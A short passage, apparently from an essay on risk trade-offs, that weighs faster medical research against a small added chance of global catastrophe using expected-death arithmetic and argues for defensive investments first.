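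The benefits of acceleration must be much larger to justify a catastrophic risk. Suppose acceleration adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills everyone. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is 83 million expected deaths. If faster medical research saved an extra two million lives a year, it would take more than 40 years to offset them, and much longer if one counts the future generations who would never be born. But the added risk depends partly on which research goes faster, and spending on vaccine factories, disease monitoring and software repair before the dangerous discoveries arrive would lower it without giving up the cures.
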